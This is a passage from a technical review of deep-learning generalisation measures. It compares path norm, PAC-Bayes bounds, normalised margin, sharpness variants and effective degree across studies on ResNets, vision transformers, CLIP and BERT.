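The tenfold change in learning rate hardly affected the test error here, though a change of that size is not obviously minor. A researcher who plotted only one of these curves could draw the wrong conclusion about how the path norm depends on the amount of data.

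Zhang and Louis suggest an explanation based on linear regression with more weights than examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data, and which one training finds depends on the algorithm. Suppose it finds the one with the smallest ℓp norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of |w|^p over all weights w. For p above 1 and up to 2, the ℓr norm of that solution keeps changing in one direction as examples are added if r is less than 2(p − 1), and levels off if r is greater. With r = 1, it levels off for p = 1.2 but not for p = 2. The same norm can therefore follow different trends depending on which solution the algorithm finds. Adam and gradient descent may differ similarly on ResNet-50, but this is only an analogy.

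The curves for other measures also changed shape. For DenseNet-121 networks trained on FashionMNIST with Adam, the weights' distance from their starting values fell and then rose as the training set grew. With momentum, it fell steadily. Two PAC-Bayes measures switched order when the learning rate changed, although the accuracy curves did not cross.

### Drift after interpolation

Once a network interpolates, meaning it classifies every training example correctly, further training may change its weights much more than its accuracy. In another experiment, Zhang and Louis tracked the path norm of a ResNet-50 as it trained on FashionMNIST. With momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the network interpolated after about 27 epochs, and its path norm then declined slowly from around 500. With Adam at the same learning rate, the network took about 114 epochs to interpolate, and its path norm rose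 from about 0.01 to 1 over the run and kept rising after interpolation. Test error stayed on a similar scale in both cases.

The Frobenius norm, the distance from the starting weights and some PAC-Bayes measures kept growing after interpolation when the networks were trained with Adam, but barely changed with momentum.

Zhang and Louis suggest that cross-entropy keeps increasing the logit scale after interpolation and that Adam amplifies this growth. That may not be the whole explanation, because if the logits grew without other changes, the inverse margin would keep falling, but it levelled off with both optimisers.

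They argue that a valid measure should not keep changing indefinitely after training error reaches zero. This is reasonable if the measure is meant to predict test error and test error has stopped changing. But a network's predictions on new images can still change after that point, and its test loss can rise while its test error falls. Continued change in the measure is therefore a fault only if the quantity it is meant to predict has stopped changing.

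### Easy and hard data

A measure can also fail by staying the same when generalisation changes. Zhang and Louis tested a PAC-Bayes measure that the field regards as one of the most reliable:

√[(‖w‖²/4σ² + ln(n/δ) + 10) / n]

The PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues uses the sum of squared weights ‖w‖², the noise σ, the chance of failure δ and the number of training examples n. The bound was less sensitive to training settings than the path norm. However, for ResNet-50 it gave almost the same values on MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors were clearly different. It also did not reflect how test error falls with more data, which happens fastest on MNIST and slowest on CIFAR-10.

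Randomly changing some of the training labels gave inconsistent results. With 10,000 training images and Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, the measure rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 as more labels became random. At a learning rate of 0.001 it stayed around 8 and followed a shallow U-shape. With momentum at 0.01 it stayed between 12 and 13. The training procedure thus affected the measure more than the share of random labels did.

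Even a tight bound can have this problem. Zhang and Louis examined PAC-Bayes bounds that Lotfi and colleagues obtained in 2022 by compressing networks. Each bound combines the compressed network's training error with a penalty for complexity. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the penalty barely changed with the number of training images. Most of the bound came from the training error, which was large and rose towards the compressed network's test error. The bounds were therefore tight mainly because compression made the networks misclassify many training images.

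### A bound that ignores training

For comparison, Zhang and Louis use the marginal-likelihood PAC-Bayes bound, which Valle-Pérez and Louis introduced in 2020. It starts from the probability P that a network with random weights labels the whole training set correctly. For two classes, the bound is

−ln(1 − error) < [ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (n − 1)

It holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, and at least 1 − γ over the random choice of a function that fits that set.

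Suppose there are 10,000 examples and δ = γ = 0.01. If P is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound limits the error to 9.7%. If the labels are harder to fit by chance, so that P is e⁻³⁰⁰⁰, the limit rises to 26%. If all possible labellings are equally likely, P is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the limit is 50%, the same as guessing.

These probabilities are too small to estimate by drawing random networks, so researchers use a Gaussian process, a statistical model of the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights. The bound depends on the architecture and training data but not on the trained weights, so it is not a generalisation measure in the usual sense.

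The bound ranked the three image datasets correctly and rose steadily with the share of random labels. The comparison between datasets is not quite equal, because Zhang and Louis calculated the bound on two-class versions of the datasets.

They also shuffled the pixels of MNIST images. Applying the same shuffle to every image removes the spatial patterns that convolutional networks rely on, but the digits remain learnable. Shuffling each image independently destroys the useful information. The table shows results for the ResNet-50 checkpoints with the best cross-entropy.

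| Pixels | Optimiser | Test error | Marginal-likelihood bound | Path norm | PAC-Bayes measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Momentum | 2.2% | 0.101 | 2,980 | 15.4 |
| Original | Adam | 1.6% | 0.101 | 0.173 | 4.5 |
| Same shuffle | Momentum | 6.0% | 0.170 | 3,375 | 13.5 |
| Same shuffle | Adam | 4.6% | 0.170 | 0.016 | 4.1 |
| Independent shuffles | Momentum | 46.0% | 0.504 | 117 | 13.8 |
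| Independent shuffles | Adam | 43.7% | 0.504 | 0.081 | 4.2 |

Only the marginal-likelihood bound rises each time the task gets harder. The PAC-Bayes measure is lower for both kinds of shuffled images than for the originals, and the path norm depends much more on the optimiser than on the images. In a fully connected network, where pixel order does not matter, the same shuffle changed neither the test error (about 3%) nor the marginal-likelihood bound (0.142).

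### A learning-rate schedule that inflates the weights

Normalisation layers allow the weights to be rescaled throughout training without changing the network's function. If multiplying all the weights by c leaves the outputs the same, it also divides the gradient by c. The learning rate must then be c² times larger to produce an equivalent update, because one factor of c offsets the smaller gradient and the other scales the update to match the larger weights.

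Zhang and Louis proved that training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay is equivalent to training with an exponentially increasing learning rate and a matching schedule of weight decay. The two networks make the same predictions at every step, but the second network's weights keep growing relative to the first's. If the ratio between their weights grows by 0.01% per step, then after 50,000 steps the second network's weights are about 150 times larger and its learning rate is about 22,000 times larger.

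They used exponential schedules to train a fully connected network, with normalisation after each hidden layer, on MNIST. As they increased the growth rate, the path norm and PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while test error barely changed. For batch normalisation, the folding step that Jiang and colleagues used in the 2019 grid would cancel this kind of growth, so the result is strongest as evidence against measures computed from the raw weights.

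### Instability scores

Zhang and Louis also measured fragility across many training settings. They trained three architectures on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. Within each combination of dataset and architecture, they took every pair of networks whose test errors differed by at most 1 percentage point and calculated

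|ln C₁ − ln C₂|

where C₁ and C₂ are the two values of the measure. The instability score is the median over these pairs. A score of 0.69, for example, means that the measure typically differs by a factor of two between networks with almost the same test error. The table gives the median score over the six combinations.

| Measure | Instability score | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0 | 1 |
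| Magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes measure | 0.084 | 1.09 |
| Inverse margin | 0.207 | 1.23 |
| PAC-Bayes measure from the dataset comparison | 0.516 | 1.68 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.9 |
| Frobenius distance from starting weights | 1.405 | 4.1 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 46.1 | About 10²⁰ |

A second score subtracts the spread between random seeds from the spread between different hyperparameters. For most measures, it was similar to or larger than the first score, so the instability comes mainly from the hyperparameters.

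Parameter count scores a perfect 0 because it is constant within each architecture, but for the same reason it cannot predict which learning rate or optimiser generalises better. Zhang and Louis accept that stability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful measure.

The scores are also hard to compare between measures. Multiplying a measure by a constant does not affect its score, but squaring it doubles the score, even though the ranking of networks stays the same. This puts products over many layers at a disadvantage. In a 50-layer network, a 2.5-fold difference in every layer multiplies to about 10²⁰. Taking the 50th root of the product would divide its score by 50 without changing the ranking. A fairer score would divide the measure's spread among networks with equal test error by its spread over all the networks.

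### Is sensitivity to training a fault?

One objection to this work is that the optimiser helps determine which function a network learns, so a good measure should depend on the optimiser. Zhang and Louis agree, but say that a measure should not change substantially when the predictions and test error stay essentially fixed. They recommend comparing networks at matched points in training, such as the first epoch with 100% training accuracy, or using changes that provably preserve the function.

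The exponential schedule meets this standard, but most of the comparisons do not fully meet it. Two networks with 10% test error can disagree on as many as 20% of test images, even when their training accuracy is the same. A large difference in path norm between such networks might reflect a real difference in what they learned, but the path norm would still be a poor guide to their error.

Others argue that newer measures already correct for scale, and that fragility comes from naive versions. The low score of the magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes measure supports this. Zhang and Louis reply that they still found reversals when they tested several normalised measures, including the path norm. Without folding, however, the path norm can still depend on the arbitrary scale that batch normalisation allows.

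The marginal-likelihood bound is stable partly because it does not take training into account, so it cannot explain why one optimiser works better than another. Its Gaussian process also cannot represent feature learning, in which a network develops new internal representations of the data. Zhang and Louis describe the bound as a calibration tool, not an oracle. Where the Gaussian process is a poor model, they recommend rerunning the tests to see whether a measure based on trained weights does better.

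### Training to a chosen margin

In *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) directly set the normalised margin, which is the margin divided by the size of the weights. They gave every input the same length and rescaled each layer to a fixed norm after every update. Their loss was the squared difference between the network's outputs and α times the correct labels, where α is a chosen target. When this loss reaches zero, every training example has the same normalised margin, set by α.

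Norm-based theory predicts that networks with larger normalised margins generalise better. Farhang and colleagues first reproduced this pattern with 1,000 MNIST images. A network trained on the true labels reached 81% test accuracy and one trained on random labels reached 8.3%, and the first had larger margins after dividing by a bound based on spectral norms. The researchers then controlled the weights and gave the randomly labelled network a target margin 100 times as large. Its normalised margins became larger than those of the network trained on true labels, but its accuracy was still only 10%.

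Farhang and colleagues also trained pairs of networks to have nearly the same margins on the same 500 images. One network in each pair also had to fit 1,000 randomly labelled images with the same target margin. These networks had an accuracy of 35%, compared with 81% for the others. In another experiment, they drew random weights until a network classified five training images correctly, then trained a second network to copy its outputs on those images. At some widths, the two kinds of network had clearly different average accuracies, even though their normalised margins matched.

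The experiments prove that the normalised margin alone does not determine generalisation, though it can still matter in more typical conditions. A correlation among normally trained networks could not have shown this, because ordinary training rarely produces large margins on random labels.

Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 1,000 correctly labelled MNIST images. They varied the normalised margin in three ways: by changing the size of the starting weights, by changing the target margin alone, and by changing the target margin with weight norms fixed. Larger normalised margins gave higher test accuracy each time, and the three curves of accuracy against margin nearly overlapped. This is good evidence that the margin, or something that all three methods change along with it, affects accuracy in this setting.

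They explain the result with a Gaussian process model in which a larger margin strengthens the signal in a network's predictions relative to random noise. Averaging m networks reduces the noise by a factor of √m, so averaging four should help as much as doubling the margin. In experiments, averages of small-margin networks did reach the accuracy of single large-margin ones.

### Pushing networks away from flat minima

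Sharpness is harder to control. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022) describes four changes to training that lower the Hessian's largest eigenvalue without improving generalisation. One of them, very high dropout, makes generalisation worse. Batch normalisation improved generalisation without changing the eigenvalue. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that both sharp and flat networks could generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks.

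In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) trained networks with a reward for high relative flatness in the last layer, a measure that is larger for sharper minima. On CIFAR-10, validation accuracy stayed around 60%, compared with about 78% for normal training. When they removed the reward after 200 epochs, accuracy recovered and the measure fell from about 2,210 to 1.9. Training networks in a similar way to avoid neural collapse, in which each class's internal representations cluster tightly, did not reduce accuracy.

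Han and colleagues conclude that relative flatness is necessary for good generalisation, but acknowledge that encouraging flatness beyond what normal training achieves does not help much. The reward also favours uncertain predictions, which works against cross-entropy, so it may have harmed accuracy in other ways. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) similarly notes that training can affect both norms and sharpness, and it is unclear which explains generalisation.

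Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a more specific problem. Han and colleagues used an upper limit on relative flatness that is easier to compute:

‖W‖² × ‖h‖² × (1 − ‖p‖²)

Here W contains the last layer's weights, h the features it receives and p the predicted probabilities. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the logits equally, so the probabilities stay the same. The exact relative flatness also stays the same, but this proxy changes. Suppose there is one feature, equal to 1, and two classes with weights 1 and −1. Adding 3 to both weights gives 4 and 2. The logits still differ by 2, but the sum of squared weights rises from 2 to 20, which makes the proxy ten times larger.

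The network's next update can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice. Opazo took 45 pairs of networks with the same predictions, shifted the weights of one network in each pair to make its proxy 100 times larger, and gave both networks one training step that included the reward. After that step, the two networks' predictions differed in every pair. In five residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, some predicted probabilities differed by 0.99 or more. Subtracting the average class weights before computing the proxy removed the difference.

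The hundredfold shift was deliberate. In normally trained residual networks, the original proxy was at most 12% above the corrected one, and weight decay narrowed the gap. But rewarding the original proxy also increases the irrelevant shift, so the intervention can make the problem worse.

In longer CIFAR-10 runs, Opazo confirmed that the reward lowers accuracy, by 10.6 percentage points on average, and that accuracy recovers once the reward is removed and the optimiser settings change as scheduled. The runs did not consistently show the delay that Han and colleagues had compared to grokking. The corrected proxy did not settle the question either, partly because it was still about 100 times the exact relative flatness in the networks trained on modular addition. In a separate test on five pairs of networks, Opazo kept the original proxy about 100 times higher in one network of each pair without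 changing that network's predictions. Both networks in each pair began to generalise at the same step.

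## Sharpness tested from small convolutional networks to transformers

Versions of sharpness did best in the 2019 grid of small convolutional networks. Later studies tested sharpness on transformers, on fine-tuned networks (existing networks trained further for a new task) and on data unlike the training set. In these studies, sharpness often had no correlation with test error, or correlated with it in the wrong direction. Some of the disagreement is because researchers also changed the definition of sharpness and the quantity it was supposed to predict.

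### Versions of sharpness

Average-case sharpness is the mean rise in training loss when every weight receives random noise. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise that any perturbation within a radius ρ can cause. The radius limits either the length of the whole perturbation (the ℓ2 version) or the change in each weight (the ℓ∞ version).

Adaptive sharpness limits each change relative to the size of the weight. The worst-case ℓ∞ version is

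max [L(w + δ) − L(w)] over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ|

where L is the training loss, w the weights and δ the perturbation. With ρ = 0.1, each weight can change by up to 10%. Standard sharpness leaves out |wᵢ|, so each weight can change by up to 0.1.

In the earlier example of v × ReLU(wx), rescaling the weights from 1 and 1 to 10 and 0.1 left the output unchanged. If each weight can change by up to 0.1, half the squared error can rise by up to 0.022 in the original network and 0.52 in the rescaled one. If each weight can instead change by up to 10%, half the squared error can rise by up to 0.022 in both networks.

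When the radius is small, worst-case sharpness measured at a minimum reflects the curvature of the loss, but elsewhere the gradient dominates. In a network that has not fitted its training data, worst-case sharpness therefore partly measures the slope of the loss.

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the logit scale. Logit normalisation corrects for this by dividing each example's logits by their standard deviation across the classes. Logits of 4, 1 and 1 have a standard deviation of 1.41 and become 2.83, 0.71 and 0.71. Logits of 40, 10 and 10 have a standard deviation of 14.1 and become the same three values. Because each example is divided by its own standard deviation, normalisation also removes some of the difference between examples the network classifies with high and low confidence.

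### From batch size to adaptive sharpness

According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, Keskar and colleagues showed in 2016 that the drop in performance from training with large batches correlates with the sharpness of the minima. This made sharpness a promising measure, but batch size could also affect sharpness and generalisation separately.

In *ASAM*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained WideResNet-28-2, a 28-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 with five values each of batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout, for 625 combinations. They kept the networks with training accuracy above 99% and compared worst-case sharpness with the generalisation gap.

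| | Standard, ℓ2 | Adaptive, ℓ2 | Standard, ℓ∞ | Adaptive, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ over all networks | 0.174 | 0.636 | 0.257 | 0.616 |
| ψ for batch size | 0.667 | 0.696 | 0.777 | 0.817 |
| ψ for learning rate | 0.563 | 0.577 | 0.797 | 0.806 |
| ψ for weight decay | −0.297 | 0.534 | −0.469 | 0.656 |
| ψ for dropout | 0.102 | −0.092 | 0.161 | 0.225 |
| Ψ | 0.259 | 0.429 | 0.316 | 0.626 |

Adaptive sharpness did much better overall, and almost all of the improvement in Ψ came from weight decay. This is likely because weight decay shrinks the weights, so a perturbation of fixed size becomes larger relative to them. The network then looks sharper by the standard definition even if it generalises better.

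The researchers tried 12 radii for each version and reported the one that gave the highest correlation with the gap, which was 0.5 for the adaptive ℓ2 version and 0.005 for the adaptive ℓ∞ version. They used the same networks to choose the radius and to score the measure, which makes the score too favourable.

Chance explains little of this, because the best of 12 unrelated measures would have a τ of about 0.04 on average among 600 networks, compared with about 0.21 among 30. The greater risk is that the best radius suits only this architecture and these training settings. To check, one would fix the radius, train a separate set of networks with other settings, and calculate τ once. Changing only the random seeds would not be enough, because the new networks would share whatever made that radius work.

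### Vision transformers, CLIP and BERT

In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on much larger networks. They looked for evidence of either a strong claim, that sharpness correlates highly with generalisation, or a weak claim, that the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too.

They compared only networks with the same architecture, and measured sharpness on the same training examples without augmentation. They did this because sharpness describes the shape of a loss surface, and changing the width, depth or data changes that surface. This test is easier for sharpness to pass than the 2019 and 2020 tests, which also varied depth and width. Failing it is therefore stronger evidence against sharpness, but passing it would not show that sharpness can rank different architectures.

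Their main measure was worst-case adaptive ℓ∞ sharpness, averaged over batches of 256 examples, and their main target was test error. They used three collections of networks that other researchers had trained:

- 56 vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, trained on ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes).
- 72 versions of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. One was the original, and the others had been fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings.
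- 50 versions of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, where the task is to judge how one sentence relates logically to another. Only the random seed differed.

| Networks | Settings that varied | τ with logit normalisation | τ without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout, random skipping of layers, final learning rate | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| CLIP | Learning rate, epochs, weight decay, label smoothing, augmentation | 0.04 | 0.20 |
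| BERT | Random seed | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The vision transformers had test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%, so a lack of variation cannot explain the low τ. With logit normalisation, sharpness separated the networks trained with dropout or random layer skipping from those trained with neither, but neither group had consistently lower test error.

Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that none of these collections supports either claim, but their tables contain a partial exception. For the vision transformers, average-case sharpness with logit normalisation had a τ between 0.42 and 0.46 at all three radii, which is too high to be chance with 56 networks. But the same measure had a τ between −0.11 and −0.25 for vision transformers first trained on a larger version of ImageNet. Those networks also generalised better than the original 56 despite much higher worst-case sharpness, which counts against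 using sharpness to compare networks with different training data.

The BERT result is harder to interpret because the networks had very similar errors on MNLI, which would have made them hard to rank even with a good measure. Hyperparameters could not have confounded the result, though, because only the seed varied.

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) tests a measure of how unevenly the curvature is spread over different directions. It uses the same 56 vision transformers and fine-tuned CLIP models, and reports a strong correlation with the generalisation gap where other versions of sharpness fail. This does not directly contradict the 2023 result for test error. Networks trained on ImageNet often do not fit all their training data, so the network with the smallest gap may not have the lowest test error. But Andriushchenko and colleagues found similar trends for their own measures with both test error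 and the generalisation gap, so the new definition may be a real improvement.

### Within and across training recipes

The poor results might have come from the transformer architecture, the larger datasets, or measuring sharpness too far from a minimum. To find out, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. They varied the learning rate, augmentation, mixup and the strength of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that penalises sharpness.

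For ResNet-18, sharpness correlated strongly with test error among networks trained with the same recipe (the combination of augmentation and mixup). Across all recipes, the correlation τ was only 0.30 with logit normalisation and −0.36 without it. As in the earlier pooling example, sharpness can help someone choose a learning rate even if it doesn't show which recipe is best.

In the vision transformers, sharpness had no strong positive correlation with test error, even among networks trained with the same recipe. Across recipes, τ was −0.20 with logit normalisation and −0.68 without it. Some networks had the same test error despite a tenfold difference in sharpness. The dataset was small and the networks had almost fitted it, so large datasets and distance from a minimum cannot fully explain the lack of a strong positive correlation.

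The radius mattered too. For worst-case adaptive ℓ∞ sharpness in ResNet-18, the values of τ across all recipes were:

| Radius | With logit normalisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.30 | −0.36 |
| 0.002 | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| 0.004 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.008 | −0.04 | 0.26 |

A researcher could get a positive or a negative correlation from either version by choosing the radius afterwards.

These networks also provide a rough check on the radii that Kwon and colleagues selected. At a radius of 0.5, adaptive ℓ2 sharpness without logit normalisation had a τ of −0.42, compared with 0.636 in the earlier study. At a radius of 0.004, close to the 0.005 chosen earlier, the ℓ∞ version had a τ of 0.25, compared with 0.616. The check is only rough because ResNet-18 has more weights, the target is test error instead of the generalisation gap, and the new family mixes several training recipes. Still,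 the results show that the earlier correlations do not hold for every family of residual networks on CIFAR-10.

The advantage of adaptive sharpness does not hold either. For ResNet-18, all the standard versions of sharpness had positive values of τ, between 0.14 and 0.30, while most adaptive versions without logit normalisation had negative values.

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found something similar for vision transformers. Augmentation and other regularisers often made them sharper, and the sharper networks generalised better more often than not. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained with augmentation, with or without SAM, had the best results and were also the sharpest.

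### Learning rate as a common cause

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that higher learning rates gave networks with lower adaptive sharpness in both architectures, especially among networks trained with the same recipe. Sharpness can therefore predict generalisation when high learning rates improve it, as they often do when a ResNet trains from random weights, but it fails when high learning rates don't help.

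They also point out that the benefit of a high learning rate is closely tied to the random noise in gradient descent. This noise is also affected by batch size, momentum and, in networks with normalisation layers, weight decay. Studies that vary all these settings may therefore be measuring one underlying trend several times.

In the results of Kwon and colleagues, adaptive ℓ∞ sharpness had a ψ between 0.66 and 0.82 for batch size, learning rate and weight decay. If all three settings act through the same noise, these results are closer to one success than three. Dropout regularises a network in a different way, and ψ for dropout was only 0.23, or −0.09 with the ℓ2 version of the measure.

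### Error on shifted data

Out-of-distribution error is the error on data that differ systematically from the training data. Many researchers expect flat minima to reduce it, because if new data shift the loss surface slightly, the loss should stay low at a flat minimum but may rise quickly at a sharp one.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found the opposite for CLIP. They tested the fine-tuned models on artistic renderings (ImageNet-R), sketches, photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong (ImageNet-A), and objects in unusual positions (ObjectNet). The values of τ between worst-case adaptive sharpness and error were:

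| Test images | With logit normalisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet-R | −0.39 | −0.51 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| ImageNet-A | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| ObjectNet | −0.47 | −0.51 |

On every shifted set, flatter networks tended to make more mistakes, possibly because of the learning rate. CLIP's original features work well on unusual images because CLIP learned from a much larger and more varied collection than ImageNet. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate makes the network flatter but changes those features more.

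That cannot explain the BERT results, because all the BERT models had the same learning rate. They were tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues such as shared words. On one part of HANS, their errors ranged from about 45% to 95%, so there was plenty of variation to predict. Worst-case sharpness had only weak negative correlations with these errors, between −0.07 and −0.24. Average-case sharpness had a τ as low as −0.58 on the shared-words part, but slightly positive values on another part.

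The sign of τ also depended on how sharpness was defined. For the 56 ImageNet transformers, average-case sharpness with logit normalisation had a positive τ of between 0.29 and 0.44 on all the shifted datasets. Sharper networks therefore do not always perform better on shifted data.

### When the right sharpness depends on the data

Andriushchenko and colleagues used a diagonal linear network to show why one definition of sharpness may not suit every problem. This network outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, where each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two trained weights, uᵢ and vᵢ. Doubling uᵢ and halving vᵢ leaves the prediction unchanged.

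Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled. At a minimum, with small perturbations suitably scaled to balance uᵢ and vᵢ,

average-case adaptive sharpness ∝ |β₁| + |β₂| + … + |β_d|

worst-case adaptive sharpness ∝ the largest |βᵢ|

Both depend only on the coefficients, so rescaling u and v does not affect them. But they can rank two predictors in opposite orders:

| Coefficients | Average-case | Worst-case |
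|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Neither average-case nor worst-case sharpness can identify the better predictor for every kind of data. Average-case sharpness favours the predictor that uses a single input, which is better if only a few inputs affect the answer, while worst-case sharpness favours the one that spreads its coefficients evenly, which is better if all the inputs matter about equally.

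The derivation is idealised because it assumes perfectly uncorrelated inputs, which would leave only one set of coefficients that fits the data best. The researchers therefore also trained 200 of these networks on a problem with 200 inputs, 90% of them irrelevant, varying the learning rate and starting weights. Average-case sharpness closely matched the sum of absolute coefficients and had a τ of about 0.8 with test loss. It could even be negatively correlated with worst-case sharpness. The researchers could identify the right version of sharpness because they knew that the true answer used few inputs, but nobody has a comparable description of ImageNet.

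### Sharpness together with complexity

In 2026, Cheng and colleagues returned to the idea behind PAC-Bayes bounds, that sharpness is informative only when combined with a measure of complexity, and tested 16 such combinations. In each setting, they fixed the architecture, dataset and optimiser, and varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum. They kept 24 to 58 networks per setting, all with a training loss of at most 0.01, and used the loss gap as the target.

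One of their complexity measures is the function norm. To calculate it, they subtract each example's average logit from its logits, square the results, sum them over a fixed set of examples and take the square root. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 1 become 2, −1 and −1, which contribute 6 to the sum.

The table shows how often each measure ranked two networks in the wrong order. Small-scale sharpness is the trace of the adaptive Hessian. Large-scale sharpness is the average rise in loss when each weight receives noise with a standard deviation of half the weight's size. The last column counts only pairs in which one network had both lower large-scale sharpness and a lower function norm.

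| Networks | Small-scale sharpness | Large-scale sharpness | Function norm | Large-scale sharpness and function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 55.4% | 13.3% | 25.7% | 1.5% |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 21.2% | 24.1% | 2.8% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 46.0% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 84.8% | 26.6% | 12.0% | 9.4% |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 58.1% | 46.3% | 29.1% | 31.3% |

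Part of the combination's large improvement over either measure alone comes from counting only the pairs on which the two measures agree. If each measure ranks 20% of pairs wrongly, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs and are wrong on only 6% of those. The combined test leaves out the other 32%, which are probably the hardest. For ResNet-18, independent mistakes would give an error rate of about 5%, so the observed 1.5% is still a real gain. For the vision transformer, they would also give about 5%, but the observed rate is worse, at 9.4%.

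The combination also worked when Cheng and colleagues pooled different networks, provided they used the function norm. The table gives the error rates for large-scale sharpness combined with two complexity measures.

| Pooled networks | Number | With weight norm | With function norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-13, with and without batch normalisation | 152 | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| The same types, trained with two optimisers | 309 | 27.0% | 6.6% |
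| The first pool plus WideResNets on CIFAR-100 | 223 | 30.7% | 2.7% |

These pooled results are much better than those of 2023, though none of the pools contains transformers. The choice of target may explain part of the difference. The function norm is essentially the scale of the logits, because doubling every logit doubles the norm. Since that scale affects the loss gap but not the error, the function norm could predict the loss gap well and test error badly. Logit normalisation, which Andriushchenko and colleagues used for many of their measures, removes the information about scale.

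The two studies agree about small perturbations in vision transformers but disagree about large perturbations. For small ones, Cheng and colleagues' error rate of 84.8% corresponds to a τ of −0.70, close to the −0.68 that Andriushchenko and colleagues found, although the targets and datasets differ. With 50% noise, Cheng and colleagues' error rates correspond to a τ of 0.73 for ResNet-18 and 0.47 for the transformer, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues' 2023 values for average-case adaptive sharpness without logit normalisation were −0.31 and −0.42 with 40% noise.

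The size of the perturbation therefore cannot explain the disagreement alone. For ResNet-18, a likely reason is that the 2023 study combined recipes with and without mixup and augmentation, since sharpness did well within each recipe. This is a weaker explanation for the transformers, where sharpness did not do well even within recipes. The choice between loss gap and test error may matter more there, and testing sharpness against both on the same transformers would help settle this. The advantage of large perturbations also needs confirmation on new networks, because Cheng and colleagues compared perturbation sizes on the same networks they used to score them.

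### Corrupted images in the 2026 benchmark

Nakai and colleagues found more support for sharpness under shifted data. They tested three convolutional architectures, trained on CIFAR-10, on two altered versions of its images. CIFAR-10-C contains common corruptions such as noise and blur, and CIFAR-10-P contains sequences of small perturbations. Many of the sharpness measures had a positive Ψ with the gap on both ordinary and altered images.

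One test used each measure to select a network from a set. Selecting by worst-case sharpness gave one of the best 20% in 61.5% of cases, compared with 50% for training loss and 20.3% for random choice. Magnitude-aware sharpness and accuracy on ordinary validation images each did so in 57.7% of cases.

The 2023 study used error on shifted data as its target, while this benchmark mainly used training accuracy minus accuracy on the altered images. An invented example shows how the two can disagree:

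| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy on ordinary test images | 90% | 75% |
| Accuracy on altered images | 70% | 62% |
| Training minus altered | 30 points | 18 points |
| Ordinary minus altered | 20 points | 13 points |

B has the smaller gap by either definition, but A makes fewer mistakes on altered images. This difference between gap and error matters little in the selection test, where a training loss of at most 0.01 means almost all the networks fit their training data, but it matters more for correlations across networks with different training accuracies. When Nakai and colleagues used accuracy on ordinary images minus accuracy on altered images as the target, the correlations were generally weaker.

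The benchmark results are consistent with the 2023 finding that sharpness can be useful for convolutional networks trained in similar ways. They do not contradict the CLIP results, because the benchmark included no transformers and its networks started from random weights, with no robust pretrained features for a high learning rate to damage.

### A simplicity measure that outperforms sharpness

*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) compares sharpness with effective degree, which describes how much a network's output bends between two examples. The method blends two images in varying proportions and fits the network's outputs for these blends with a sum of Chebyshev polynomials. It then multiplies the absolute value of each coefficient by the polynomial's degree and adds the products. For example, a fit with coefficients 0.5 for degree 1 and 0.1 for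 degree 3 has an effective degree of 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. The final value is an average over many pairs of images.

To test predictors of the accuracy gap, the study trained ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, each with 27 combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight decay, and averaged three seeds per combination. Effective degree had a strong positive correlation with the gap in both architectures and did better than standard and adaptive sharpness.

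For CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, the study analysed networks trained with and without mixup separately. In both groups, effective degree correlated positively with the gap and sharpness correlated negatively. This agrees with the 2023 conclusion that sharpness is a poor guide for CLIP, and pooling the two groups is not the reason. The sharpness correlation is more negative than in 2023, when τ was close to zero or slightly positive, but the 2023 figure was for ordinary ImageNet error rather than the gap.

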